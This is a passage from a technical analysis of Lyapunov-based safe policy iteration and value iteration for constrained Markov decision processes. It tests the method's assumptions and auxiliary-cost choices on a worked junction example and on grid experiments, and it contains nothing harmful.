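The other fraction ensures that the induced set contains the optimal policy. The function $L_{\epsilon^*}$ exceeds $D_{\pi^*}$ by a surplus that varies from state to state. Switching from the baseline to the optimal policy may move the agent towards states with a larger surplus, and the allowance at its current state has to cover the increase. If the two policies are close enough at every state, the increase is always smaller than the current state's margin, $\epsilon^*(x)-\epsilon(x)$.

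Theorem 1 combines these facts. Under Assumption 1, $L_{\epsilon^*}$ is a valid Lyapunov function and its induced set contains an optimal policy.

Theorem 2 shows that dynamic programming then solves the constrained problem. Chow and colleagues define a safe Bellman operator, which minimises over the permitted action probabilities only. Applying it repeatedly, from any bounded starting function $V_0$, gives the sequence

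$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min_{\pi\text{ permitted at }x}\;T_{\pi,c}[V_k](x),$$

with the value zero at the terminal state. A policy is permitted at $x$ if its action probabilities there satisfy the Lyapunov constraint of $L_{\epsilon^*}$. The sequence converges to a unique fixed point $V^*$. Under Assumption 1, $V^*(x_0)$ is the optimal cost of the CMDP, and an agent that takes the minimising action probabilities at each state follows an optimal policy.

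The proof shows that the policy returned by dynamic programming has the same cost as the optimal constrained policy. The returned policy belongs to the induced set, so it is feasible and its cost cannot be lower than the constrained optimum. The optimal policy also belongs to the induced set, and dynamic programming minimizes cost over that set, so the returned policy's cost cannot be higher either.

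The junction example shows how this works with the ideal auxiliary cost from Lemma 1, which is 0.5 at $s_2$ and zero elsewhere. We work backwards from $s_2$, where the agent may choose any $p_2$ up to 0.5. The cost is lowest at $p_2=0.5$, so $V^*(s_2)=7-6\times0.5=4$. At $s_1$ the agent must go around, which adds 4 to the cost, so $V^*(s_1)=8$, the constrained optimum. We can choose the action at each junction separately because $L$ has already divided the budget between them.

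Chong and colleagues' result on lowered limits connected the optimality of a CMDP with Bellman's principle before Theorem 2, which Chow and colleagues call the first result to do so, to the best of their knowledge. Both results recover dynamic programming by giving each state its own allowance, and in both, setting that allowance requires information about the optimal policy.

### Testing Assumption 1 with numbers

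Substituting the definition of $\epsilon^*$ into the slack requirement turns it into a limit on the distance between the policies:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)\;\le\;\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{2\,\overline T^{2}D_{\max}}\quad\text{at every non-terminal }x.$$

At the junctions the right-hand side is $0.5/(2\times16)$, or about 0.016. (The other requirement is looser here, allowing a distance of about 0.042 with $\overline D=2$.) The true distance at $s_2$ is 0.5, about 32 times the limit, so the cautious baseline fails even in a problem with only two decisions.

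Longer episodes make the condition much stricter, because the length enters as a square. Chow and colleagues test their algorithms on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent travels to a goal and incurs a constraint cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and the usual threshold is 5. The slack can therefore be at most 5, and the distance at most

$$\frac{5}{2\times200^2}=0.0000625.$$

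At every cell, the baseline's action probabilities would have to match the optimal ones to within less than one part in ten thousand. The requirement is still strict with discounting, which replaces $\overline T$ with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same slack, a discount factor of 0.99 allows a distance of only 0.00025.

A deterministic baseline almost never satisfies Assumption 1. The linear programme over visit counts showed that, with a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. In every other state, that policy always takes one action, so its distance from a deterministic baseline is either 0 or 1. Assumption 1 never allows a distance above $1/(2\overline T)$, because the fraction containing $\overline D$ is at most 1. The baseline must therefore take the optimal action in every state but one, and in the remaining state the optimal policy must take the baseline's action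 almost every time. Chow and colleagues start planning from the policy that minimises constraint cost, which can always be deterministic and ignores the objective cost.

It might seem that a baseline could come to satisfy the condition as it improves. Chow and colleagues appeal to this idea when they justify recomputing $L$ after each update: once the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, Theorem 1 applies. But the slack shrinks as the baseline approaches an optimal policy that spends the whole budget, and the permitted distance shrinks with it. Suppose the baseline goes around $h_1$ and through $h_2$ with probability $q$, which is below 0.5. Its distance from the optimum at $s_2$ is $0.5-q$, and its slack is also $0.5-q$. The condition requires

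$$0.5-q\;\le\;\frac{0.5-q}{32},$$

which is false for every $q$ below 0.5, however close.

The same thing happens in every CMDP whose optimal policy spends the whole budget. The 2018 paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the paper's own quantities:

1. If $D_{\pi^*}(x_0)=d_0$, the slack equals $D_{\pi^*}(x_0)-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$. By Lemma 1, this is the expected total of the ideal cost $\epsilon$ under the baseline.
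2. The bound $\epsilon^*$ is at least twice as large as it needs to be. Moving from one policy to the other shifts a probability of $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ between actions, and the future constraint costs of two actions differ by at most $\overline T D_{\max}$. So $\epsilon(x)$ is at most $\overline T D_{\max}\mathrm{TV}(x)$, which is half of $\epsilon^*(x)$.
3. An episode has at most $\overline T$ steps, so the slack is at most $\tfrac12\overline T\max_x\epsilon^*(x)$.
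4. Assumption 1 requires $\max_x\epsilon^*(x)$ to be no more than the slack divided by $\overline T$, and therefore no more than half of itself. Since it cannot be negative, it must be zero.

The baseline must then equal the optimal policy at every state. The assumption can hold for a different baseline only if the optimal policy leaves some of the budget unspent. In that case the limit has no effect on the optimal cost. If a policy that ignored the limit had a lower cost, the agent could use the spare budget to follow it in a small fraction of episodes, reducing its own cost while staying feasible. Theorems 1 and 2 are correct, but they give no way to reach the optimum in problems where the limit raises the optimal cost.

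Even where the assumption could hold, checking it requires a good estimate of the distance to the optimal policy, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, raised the same objection and said after the authors' reply that the strong assumptions remained a concern.

Another NIPS reviewer criticised the requirement that every stationary policy finish within $\overline T$ steps. If some policy can return to a state, it can return again with the same probability, so no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough. The assumption therefore implies that an agent never visits the same state twice. The reviewer noted that the experiments do not appear to satisfy this. An agent on a grid can walk back and forth between two cells. A cut-off after 200 steps meets the assumption only if the state includes the elapsed time,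 which would turn the 625 cells into as many as 125,000 states.

None of this affects feasibility. The safety proof works for any valid Lyapunov function, and Assumption 1 concerns only whether one particular function is valid and permits the optimal policy.

### Maximising the total auxiliary cost

In place of $\epsilon^*$, Chow and colleagues use an auxiliary cost $\tilde\epsilon$ that they can compute from the baseline alone. They reason that a larger auxiliary cost gives a larger induced set, and that a larger set is more likely to contain the optimal policy. So they look for the largest total that the slack allows:

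$$\tilde\epsilon\in\arg\max_{\epsilon\ge0}\;\sum_x\epsilon(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x n_B(x)\,\epsilon(x)\le d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

This is a linear programme with one budget constraint, much like a shopper who wants as many items as possible for a fixed sum. A unit of auxiliary cost at state $x$ has a price of $n_B(x)$, and every unit counts equally towards the total, so the solution buys only the cheapest kind. It puts the whole slack on the state $\underline x$ that the baseline visits least:

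$$\tilde\epsilon(\underline x)=\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{n_B(\underline x)},\qquad\tilde\epsilon(x)=0\text{ elsewhere.}$$

The formula fails if the baseline never visits some state, because it then divides by zero. Auxiliary cost at that state uses none of the budget, so it can grow without limit, and the programme has no maximum whenever there is slack. This follows directly from the formula, but neither the 2018 paper nor its 2019 successor discusses it. At the junctions, the cautious baseline never visits $h_1$ or $h_2$, so the programme has no maximum.

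Setting a large finite value at the hazard by hand does not help. With $\epsilon(h_2)=100$ and zero at the junctions, the constraint at $s_2$ is $p_2\le 0/101$, so the agent still may not enter $h_2$. If the designer also puts 0.5 on $s_2$, the 100 at the hazard lowers the permitted probability from 0.5 to about 0.005. The total auxiliary cost rises from 0.5 to 100.5, but the induced set shrinks. A larger auxiliary cost therefore does not always give a larger set, contrary to the reasoning behind the programme.

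The same weakness appears when the baseline visits every state. Suppose the agent slips into $h_1$ on 1% of its attempts to go around it, and into $h_2$ on 2%. The cautious baseline now has a constraint cost of 0.03 and a slack of 0.47. Its least-visited state is $h_1$, with 0.01 expected visits, so the programme assigns that state an auxiliary cost of $0.47/0.01=47$. This solution is valid and uses the entire slack. But the auxiliary cost at both junctions is zero, so the agent is not allowed to enter either hazard deliberately, and the update returns the baseline unchanged.

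In a large problem, the least-visited state is usually unimportant. On the noisy grid, random moves can carry the baseline into remote cells. If it visits the least-visited cell once in a million episodes and has a slack of 5, the programme assigns that cell an auxiliary cost of 5 million. No policy could incur a constraint cost above 200 there, so nearly all of the allowance is useless, and the agent gains no freedom on its normal route.

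This problem arises because the programme's objective omits the objective cost $c$. A useful allocation would put the slack where each unit of constraint cost saves the most travel time or energy, which is $s_2$ at the junctions. To find that place in general, the designer would have to weigh the savings at every state against their effects on the shared budget, which amounts to solving the original problem.

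### Spreading the slack evenly

Chow and colleagues also give a simpler solution, in which the auxiliary cost is the same at every non-terminal state. The expected total of a constant cost is the constant times the expected number of steps, so the largest constant that the slack allows is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mathbb E[T^*\mid x_0,\pi_B]}.$$

This value is always finite, because an episode has at least one step. It gives the agent some freedom in every state where it has a choice. Computing it requires only the slack and the expected episode length, both of which an agent without a model can estimate from experience. With discounting, the constant becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the slack.

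If the expected length takes too much computation, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the upper bound $\overline T$ instead. This is safe because a larger denominator gives a smaller auxiliary cost, but it can leave much of the budget unused. At the junctions, the cautious baseline takes two steps and the longest episode takes four, so using the upper bound halves the constant from 0.25 to 0.125. On the grid, dividing a slack of 5 by 200 gives 0.025. If stepping onto an obstacle raises the required allowance by about 1 compared with the baseline's move, the agent may do so with a probability of only 2.5% at any one cell. If the baseline reaches the goal in 50 steps on average, dividing by 50 would allow a probability of 10%.

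One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the auxiliary cost has to be constant. Safety does not require this, since any non-negative allocation within the slack is valid. Keeping it constant is useful because it avoids the all-or-nothing solution of the linear programme.

### Three allocations compared

The earlier constraints on $p_1$ and $p_2$ let us compare allocations for a single update from the cautious baseline. A constant auxiliary cost of 0.25 applies at the hazards as well as the junctions, so each hazard needs an extra allowance of 1.25, and the agent may enter the hazard at each junction with probability $0.25/1.25=0.2$. Each of the other two allocations puts the full 0.5 on one junction and nothing elsewhere. In every case the agent enters each hazard as often as the constraint permits, because this lowers the objective cost.

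| Auxiliary cost | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Constraint cost | Objective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 at every state | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 at $s_1$ only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 at $s_2$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

All three policies are within the threshold of 0.5 and have a lower cost than the baseline's 11. The allocations differ only in how conservative they are, that is, how much of the possible cost reduction they rule out. Putting the whole budget on $s_2$ gives the optimum, consistent with Lemma 1. Moving it all to $s_1$ is more conservative because each unit used at that hazard lowers the cost by 3 instead of 6.

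The constant version uses only 0.4 of the 0.5 budget. The remaining 0.1 goes to the auxiliary cost of time inside the hazards, because the agent makes 0.4 hazard visits per episode on average and each adds 0.25. If the designer applied the 0.25 only at the junctions, the agent could enter each hazard with probability 0.25, use the full budget and reduce its objective cost to 8.75. Dividing the slack by the length of the longest possible episode leaves more of the budget unused. The resulting constant of 0.125 lets the agent enter each hazard with probability $0.125/1.125=1/9$, for an objective cost of 10 and a constraint cost of about 0.22. Recomputing the auxiliary cost for a second update may let the agent use some of the remaining budget.

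The constant allocation still beats the allocation to $s_1$, and a designer who does not know where the savings are has good reason to prefer it. If the objective costs at the junctions were reversed, so that each hazard visit saved 6 at $s_1$ and 3 at $s_2$, putting everything on $s_1$ would give a cost of 8, putting everything on $s_2$ would give 9.5, and the constant allocation would still give 9.2. In this example, the constant allocation ranks second of the three in both cases.

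### Is the substitute an upper bound?

In 2019, Chow and colleagues described $\tilde\epsilon$ as a "tight upper-bound" on the auxiliary cost whose induced set contains an optimal policy. The later conference version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, keeps the description. A reader could take this to mean that $\tilde\epsilon$ leaves at least as much room for improvement at each state as that auxiliary cost does.

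The junctions show that this is wrong in general. At $s_2$, the constant version gives $\tilde\epsilon=0.25$, which is smaller than both the theoretical cost $\epsilon^*=4$ used in Theorem 1 and the exact cost of 0.5 from Lemma 1. The agent may therefore enter $h_2$ with a probability of only 0.2. The linear programme's solution is no better as an upper bound, since it is zero at every state but one.

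The description does hold for the constant version under Assumption 1, which requires $\epsilon^*$ to be at most the slack divided by $\overline T$. The constant is the slack divided by the expected episode length. That length is at most $\overline T$, so the constant is at least as large as $\epsilon^*$. But when the optimal policy spends the whole budget, Assumption 1 holds only if the baseline is already optimal and $\epsilon^*$ is zero everywhere. The 2019 paper introduces the substitute in its main text but states the assumption only in an appendix.

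The mistake does not make the algorithms unsafe. Their safety depends on the expected total of $\tilde\epsilon$ staying within the slack, and a true upper bound on $\epsilon^*$ would violate that condition at the junctions.

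## Running safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

With the constant auxiliary cost, one update at the junctions lowers the objective cost from 11 to 9.2 and leaves 0.1 of the budget unused. The new policy is feasible, so the agent can use it as the next baseline, build a new $L$ and update again. Chow and colleagues repeat this update in two planning algorithms for a known model, safe policy iteration and safe value iteration. These adapt policy iteration and value iteration, the standard dynamic programming methods for unconstrained problems.

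### Safe policy iteration

The algorithm starts from a feasible policy $\pi_0$, such as the one that minimises the constraint cost. For $k=0,1,2,\dots$ it then does the following.

1. Evaluate the baseline $\pi_k$. This means computing its objective cost $C_{\pi_k}(x)$ and constraint value $D_{\pi_k}(x)$ at every state, by solving a system of linear equations for each.
2. Rebuild the Lyapunov function. The slack is now $d_0-D_{\pi_k}(x_0)$. Choose an auxiliary cost $\epsilon_k$ that fits within it, and let $L_k$ be the expected total of $d+\epsilon_k$ under $\pi_k$.
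3. At each state $x$, solve a small linear programme for the new action probabilities:

$$\min_{\pi(\cdot|x)}\;\sum_a\pi(a|x)\Big[c(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,C_{\pi_k}(x')\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_k(a|x)\big)Q_{L_k}(x,a)\le\epsilon_k(x).$$

4. Take the new probabilities as $\pi_{k+1}$ and return to step 1. Stop when the objective cost has almost ceased to fall.

The published pseudocode computes $\epsilon_k$ by solving the linear programme that maximises the total auxiliary cost. The constant $\epsilon_k$ also works, because the proofs of feasibility and improvement require only a valid $L_k$.

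Chow and colleagues prove that every policy is feasible if $\pi_0$ is, because each update picks $\pi_{k+1}$ from the set of policies induced by a valid Lyapunov function $L_k$.

The objective cost also never rises, at any state. The old probabilities satisfy the constraint in step 3, so the minimum cannot be worse than keeping them:

$$T_{\pi_{k+1},c}[C_{\pi_k}](x)\;\le\;C_{\pi_k}(x)\quad\text{at every }x.$$

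Applying the operator again preserves the inequality, and repeated application turns the left-hand side into $C_{\pi_{k+1}}(x)$. Hence $C_{\pi_{k+1}}(x)\le C_{\pi_k}(x)$.

The third property is convergence. Costs converge because they never rise and cannot fall below the unconstrained optimum. The policies might still alternate between equally good choices, so Chow and colleagues make each solution unique by adding a strictly concave term to the choice of $\epsilon_k$ and a strictly convex term to the policy update. They suggest using a small entropy term. However, such a term can make the agent accept a slightly higher cost in exchange for a lower penalty, so the exact guarantee that cost never rises holds only for the algorithm without it. In their proof, they also treat the updates as if they stopped after finitely many iterations, but at the junctions the updates converge without ever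 stopping.

None of these properties implies that the limit is optimal, and Chow and colleagues state that their algorithms have no optimality guarantee. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, reaches a similar result for deterministic policies with a constraint at every state. Each policy is feasible and at least as good as the last, but the sequence may end at a local optimum. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also prove steady improvement under a different state-by-state constraint, but do not establish how far the result is from the optimum.

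Chow and colleagues give a bound on that distance in an appendix, but it does not help. As printed, it subtracts the baseline's cost from the highest possible cost, which would make sense for rewards but here would make the worst possible baseline count as optimal. A corrected version would start from the baseline's cost and subtract the reduction guaranteed at each update, which is the predicted reduction minus an error term. On the first update at the junctions, the predicted reduction is 1.8 and the error term is about 2.3, so the corrected bound guarantees no reduction.

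### Safe value iteration

Policy iteration computes the exact objective cost of each policy before improving it, whereas value iteration keeps an estimate $Q_k(x,a)$ of the cost of taking action $a$ at $x$ and refines it by one step per iteration. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary $Q_0$ and a Lyapunov function $L_0$ with zero auxiliary cost. Such an $L_0$ is the constraint value function of some feasible policy, so value iteration also needs a feasible starting policy.

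1. At each state, choose the probabilities $\pi_k(\cdot|x)$ that minimise $\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q_k(x,a)$ among those that $L_k$ permits.
2. Update the estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$Q_{k+1}(x,a)=c(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,Q_k(x',a').$$

3. Take $\pi_k$ as the baseline, compute its constraint cost and slack, and build $L_{k+1}$.
4. Repeat with the new estimate and the new Lyapunov function.

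The algorithm reduces computation only for the objective. Step 3 still requires the constraint value of every new policy, because an $L$ built from a rough estimate could exceed the threshold.

Every policy is still feasible because feasibility depends on $L_k$, not on the quality of $Q_k$. But the cost can rise. Suppose the initial policy enters each hazard with probability 0.2, for a cost of 9.2, and $Q_0$ wrongly assigns both detours a lower cost than the hazards. The first update then sends the agent around both hazards, which is safe but raises the cost to 11.

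Chow and colleagues also state that value iteration converges. Their proof shows that the influence of the initial estimate fades, because after $K$ steps it affects only episodes that are still running. The estimate then approaches the cost of an agent that switches between the generated policies at each step. This is weaker than showing that the policies converge, since $L_k$ and the permitted probabilities could keep changing.

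### The junctions, update by update

The cautious baseline and the constant auxiliary cost show how policy iteration behaves after the first update. When the agent already enters a hazard with probability $p$, the Lyapunov constraint allows it to raise that probability by $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. An episode takes two steps at the junctions plus one for each hazard visit, so its expected length is 2 plus the constraint cost. If the slack is $s$, the constraint cost is $0.5-s$, and therefore

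$$\epsilon=\frac{s}{2.5-s},\qquad\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}=\frac{s}{2.5}.$$

Both probabilities rise by $0.4s$. Together they use $0.8s$ of the budget, so each update leaves one fifth of the previous slack.

| Updates completed | Hazard probability at each junction | Constraint cost | Slack left | Objective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 8.84 |
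| 3 | 0.248 | 0.496 | 0.004 | 8.768 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.75 |

The first three updates achieve more than 99% of the total reduction. In the limit, the policy uses the whole budget, but its cost of 8.75 is above the optimum of 8 because it uses half the budget at $s_1$, where doing so reduces the cost less.

The agent splits the budget this way because step 3 never compares savings at different states. If entering a hazard saves anything, the agent enters it as often as the constraint permits. Suppose going through $h_1$ saved only 0.01. The agent would still end with a probability of 0.25 at each junction and would lower its cost by about 1.5, half the reduction of 3 under the optimal policy. If going through $h_1$ saved nothing and the agent broke the tie by going around, the unused slack would return at every update and all of it would eventually reach $s_2$, giving the full reduction.

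### Why the updates stall

Once the slack is gone, the auxiliary cost must be zero at every state the baseline visits, and $L$ equals the baseline's constraint value function there. Any policy in the induced set has a constraint value no higher than $L$, so $D$ cannot rise at any of these states.

At the limit of 8.75, the allowance $D(s_2)$ is 0.25, but the optimal policy requires 0.5. The optimal policy gives up $h_1$ in exchange, which would leave the constraint value at the start unchanged, but the update cannot make this trade with so small an allowance at $s_2$.

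The update also prevents moving budget from $s_2$ to $s_1$, even though this would not raise $D$ at any state. The constraint at $s_1$ uses allowances of 1.25 at $h_1$ and 0.25 at $s_2$, both calculated as if the agent will keep entering $h_2$ a quarter of the time. These allowances stay fixed during the update, so $p_1$ cannot exceed 0.25 even if $p_2$ falls to zero in the same update.

Chang separates these two restrictions. One set contains all policies whose constraint value is no higher than the baseline's at any state. A smaller set contains only the ones that pass a one-step test, which for deterministic policies is the Lyapunov constraint with zero auxiliary cost. Better policies may lie in the larger set but outside the smaller one, and Chang reports no easy way to search for them.

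The guarantee that cost never rises at any state can also keep policy iteration from reaching the best policy. Suppose the savings were reversed, so that $h_1$ saved 6 and $h_2$ saved 3, and the agent had spent its whole budget on $h_2$. The best policy would spend the budget on $h_1$ instead. This lowers the cost from the start but raises the cost from $s_2$, so policy iteration can never move to that policy. Chang knows of no method that improves a feasible policy step by step at the start state alone, and attributes the difficulty to the interdependence between states.

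### What would free the budget

Changing the allocation helps only while slack remains. Putting all 0.5 on $s_2$ in the first update reaches the optimum immediately. If the designer instead runs one update with the constant version and then switches, the remaining 0.1 can raise $p_2$ from 0.2 to 0.3, which gives a final cost of 8.6. After two updates, only 0.02 remains, and the best final cost is 8.72.

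In a small known model, the designer can try several allocations and keep the policy with the lowest cost, since all of them are feasible. But trying each of 625 cells as the sole recipient of the slack would multiply the computation in one iteration by 625, and it would still miss allocations that divide the slack between several cells.

The alternative is to restart from a more cautious baseline that visits the hazards less often. Returning to the policy that goes around both hazards restores the full slack, but the constant version then leads back to a cost of 8.75. A partial retreat works better. Suppose the agent stops entering $h_1$ but still enters $h_2$ a quarter of the time. Its cost rises to 9.5 and its slack to 0.25. Further updates divide this slack equally, so the probabilities tend to 0.125 and 0.375, and the cost tends to 8.375. Another retreat at $s_1$ leads to 8.1875, and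 each later one halves the remaining gap to 8.

The designer has to know where to retreat, because giving up $h_2$ instead raises the cost to 10.25 at first and leads to a final cost of 9.125, which is worse than before. Each retreat also breaks the guarantee that the cost never rises. During planning on a computer, this only adds computing time, because nobody has to run the intermediate policies. But an agent that learns by acting would perform worse after each retreat until it recovered.

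When a policy stops improving, Chang proposes applying an ordinary policy improvement that ignores the constraint, then checking whether the result is feasible. If it is feasible and has a lower cost, the agent can adopt it. If it is feasible and has the same cost everywhere, the current policy was already optimal. Otherwise, the check continues with another unconstrained improvement. At the junctions, the first improvement produces a policy that goes through both hazards every time, with a constraint cost of 2. Further improvements return the same policy, so the check doesn't help the agent improve.

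### Two more conservative surrogates

Chow and colleagues compare their algorithms with two simpler ways of turning the limit into a condition at each state. Neither uses a baseline policy to set the amount allowed at each state.

The step-wise surrogate divides the threshold equally among the steps of the longest possible episode. At each state, the expected constraint cost of the next state must satisfy

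$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,d(x')\;\le\;\frac{d_0}{\overline T}.$$

If the start state is safe, an episode of at most $\overline T$ steps then has an expected total of at most $d_0$. At the junctions, the right-hand side is $0.5/4=0.125$. The agent may enter each hazard with probability 0.125, which gives a cost of 9.875 and uses half the budget. It cannot use the other half later, because the limit per step does not depend on how much of the budget the agent has used.

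On a grid with a threshold of 5 and episodes of up to 200 steps, the surrogate limits the chance of landing on an obstacle at the next step to 2.5%. If 5% of moves go in a random direction, an agent with obstacles on three sides has a 3.75% chance of slipping onto one of them, even when it aims for the free cell. No action satisfies the surrogate there, although the original problem may have many feasible policies.

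The super-martingale surrogate, which Chow and colleagues take from a 1998 paper on multi-criteria reinforcement learning, replaces the constraint value function with a larger one. It is the solution of

$$V(x)=\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,\max\Big\{d_0,\;d(x)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big\},$$

with $V=0$ once the episode is over. The agent first finds the policies that minimise $V$ at every state. If the minimum at the start is no more than $d_0$, all these policies are feasible, and the agent picks the one with the lowest objective cost.

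The maximum applies to each action before the average over actions, so an agent cannot offset a risky action with a safe one. At $s_2$, going around gives a value of 0.5 and going through gives 1. Any chance of going through raises the average above its minimum of 0.5, so the only remaining policy goes around both hazards, at a cost of 11.

Noise makes the test even harder to pass. Every state before the end has a value of at least $d_0$, and any constraint cost the agent incurs before it comes within one step of the end adds to that. The start value can therefore stay at $d_0$ only if the agent has no chance of touching an obstacle before that point. On a noisy grid, the test would fail for almost any map with obstacles along the way, however high the threshold.

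### The planning experiment

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on their 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, using the threshold of 5 and the cut-off at 200 steps. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is at a random position on the opposite side. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells, but 5% of the time it moves to a random neighbour instead. The reward is −1 for each move and 1,000 for reaching the goal. They varied the share of cells with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 trials.

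The comparison included both surrogates, each solved by policy iteration and by value iteration, as well as the Lagrangian method and the exact linear programme over visit counts. It also included two policies at the extremes, one that maximised the return without regard to obstacles and one that minimised the constraint cost. Each method started from the cost-minimising policy.

| Method | Constraint | Return |
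|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Within the limit at every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | Within the limit at every density | Near-optimal at low density, worse as density grows |
| Four surrogate versions | Within the limit | Close to the initial policy |
| Lagrangian | Begins to exceed the limit as density grows | Near-optimal in most settings |

Both safe algorithms stayed feasible throughout, which supports the proofs where they apply. The results also show that policy iteration can find good policies from a very cautious start, even though that start fails Assumption 1 and the theory guarantees no particular level of performance.

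Chow and colleagues attribute the decline of value iteration to numerical instability, but the stall may also contribute. Value iteration allocates slack while its cost estimates are still poor, so it can use the budget on a shortcut that only appears valuable. When the estimates improve, the agent can abandon a useless shortcut and recover that budget, but it cannot move budget away from a shortcut that still saves a little. Higher obstacle densities leave less slack for correcting such choices, because even the most cautious route meets more obstacles.

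They also attribute the Lagrangian method's constraint violations to numerical issues. The junctions suggest a structural cause as well, because an infeasible deterministic policy can have the same Lagrangian value as the optimal policy even when the multiplier is correct.

The experiment uses only one type of map, one noise level and one threshold, and the planner knows every transition probability. The stall did not prevent good results on these maps, where a route can often avoid obstacles with little increase in cost. The experiment provides less evidence about problems like the junctions, where a few states offer much larger savings than the rest.

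### Computation and the exact alternative

Let $|X|$ be the number of non-terminal states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Each iteration solves $|X|$ linear programmes, one per state, with $|A|$ variables and $|A|+2$ constraints each. Chow and colleagues estimate the total work over $K$ iterations, including evaluation, as

$$O\big(K|X||A|^3+K|X|^2|A|^2\big),$$

compared with $O(|X|^3|A|^3)$ for the exact programme. The safe algorithms are therefore cheaper if $K$ is much smaller than $|X||A|$, which Chow and colleagues say is the case in practice.

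The worst case does not support this. They cite a bound on $K$ for policy iteration of order $|X||A|\,\overline T\log\overline T$, and substituting it makes the safe algorithm slower than the exact programme by a factor of $\overline T\log\overline T$. The bound also comes from work on ordinary dynamic programming, where the permitted actions stay fixed across iterations, whereas here they change with every new $L$. At the junctions the updates never finish, so the designer has to choose a tolerance at which to stop.

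Chow and colleagues measured running times on a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, solving the small programmes with SciPy, a general-purpose numerical library. The totals below follow from their figures.

| Method | Time per iteration | Iterations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | about 25 seconds | 60 | about 1,500 seconds (25 minutes) |
| Safe value iteration | about 25 seconds | about 200 | about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) |
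| Exact linear programme | not applicable | not applicable | over 9,500 seconds (more than 2 hours 38 minutes) |

Policy iteration was thus about six times as fast as the exact programme, and value iteration about twice as fast. The complexity formulas suggest a much larger advantage, with a ratio of about 240 for 3,600 cells, four actions and 60 iterations. The 25 seconds also seem to cover only the policy update, so evaluating each policy may take additional time.

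Better software could change the comparison in either direction. Each small programme took about 7 milliseconds, which is long for a problem with four unknowns. It can always be solved by mixing at most two actions, so a short routine could compare all the pairs directly. The exact programme has 14,400 unknowns, but almost all of its coefficients are zero because each move leads to only a few cells. A solver that exploits this could be far faster.

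A designer who has the model and can wait for the exact programme should normally solve it. Its main drawback is the computation time, which is spent only once, whereas a policy with a cost of 8.75 instead of 8 is about 9% worse in every episode. Feasible intermediate policies have little value in this setting because nobody needs to run them. The choice is even clearer on a smaller map. If the time grows with the cube of the number of states, the 25-by-25 grid would take only about 50 seconds.

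Safe policy iteration is the better choice when the exact programme is too large for the available time or memory. The designer can stop it after any iteration and still have a feasible policy, and on the 60-by-60 grid the first improved policy took about 25 seconds. An interior-point solver for the exact programme may not produce a usable policy until it is nearly done. It also helps to solve a smaller version of the problem both ways, to see how much the chosen allocation loses before relying on it at full size.

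## Learning the constraints from samples when actions are discrete

The planning algorithms need the transition probabilities. An agent that does not know them observes only individual steps, each consisting of a state $x$, the action $a$ taken, the costs $c$ and $d$ incurred, and the next state $x'$. Chow and colleagues adapt their two algorithms to such data. Safe DQN adapts value iteration using the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Safe DPI adapts policy iteration.

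### Three critics

A critic is a network that estimates an expected total from experience. Both algorithms train three of them:

- $\hat Q(x,a)$ estimates the objective cost still to come after action $a$ at $x$.
- $\hat Q_D(x,a)$ estimates the constraint cost still to come if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the baseline.
- $\hat Q_T(x,a)$ estimates how many steps the episode will still last under the same assumption, counting the current one.

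The agent needs the episode-length critic because the constant auxiliary cost $\tilde\epsilon$ applies at every step. Its expected total over the rest of the episode is $\tilde\epsilon$ times the expected number of steps, so

$$\hat Q_L(x,a)=\hat Q_D(x,a)+\tilde\epsilon\,\hat Q_T(x,a).$$

The same two critics, read at the start state, supply the auxiliary cost:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\frac{d_0-\sum_a\pi_k(a|x_0)\,\hat Q_D(x_0,a)}{\sum_a\pi_k(a|x_0)\,\hat Q_T(x_0,a)}.$$

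This is the estimated slack divided by the estimated episode length. Because the critics are separate, a change in $\tilde\epsilon$ alters $\hat Q_L$ immediately, and neither network has to learn a new quantity.

For the cautious baseline at the junctions, perfect critics would give a start-state constraint cost of 0 and a length of 2, so $\tilde\epsilon=0.5/2=0.25$.

| State and action | $\hat Q_D$ | $\hat Q_T$ | $\hat Q_L$ |
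|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, around | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $s_1$, through | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| $s_2$, around | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $s_2$, through | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

At each junction, going through needs 1.25 more than going around. The agent may therefore enter with probability $0.25/1.25=0.2$, as in the planning calculation.

The agent can update its policy without knowing the transition model $P$, although one NIPS reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper objected that the update requires it. The definition of $Q_L$ contains $P(x'|x,a)$, but the learned critics estimate $Q_L$ from sampled next states.

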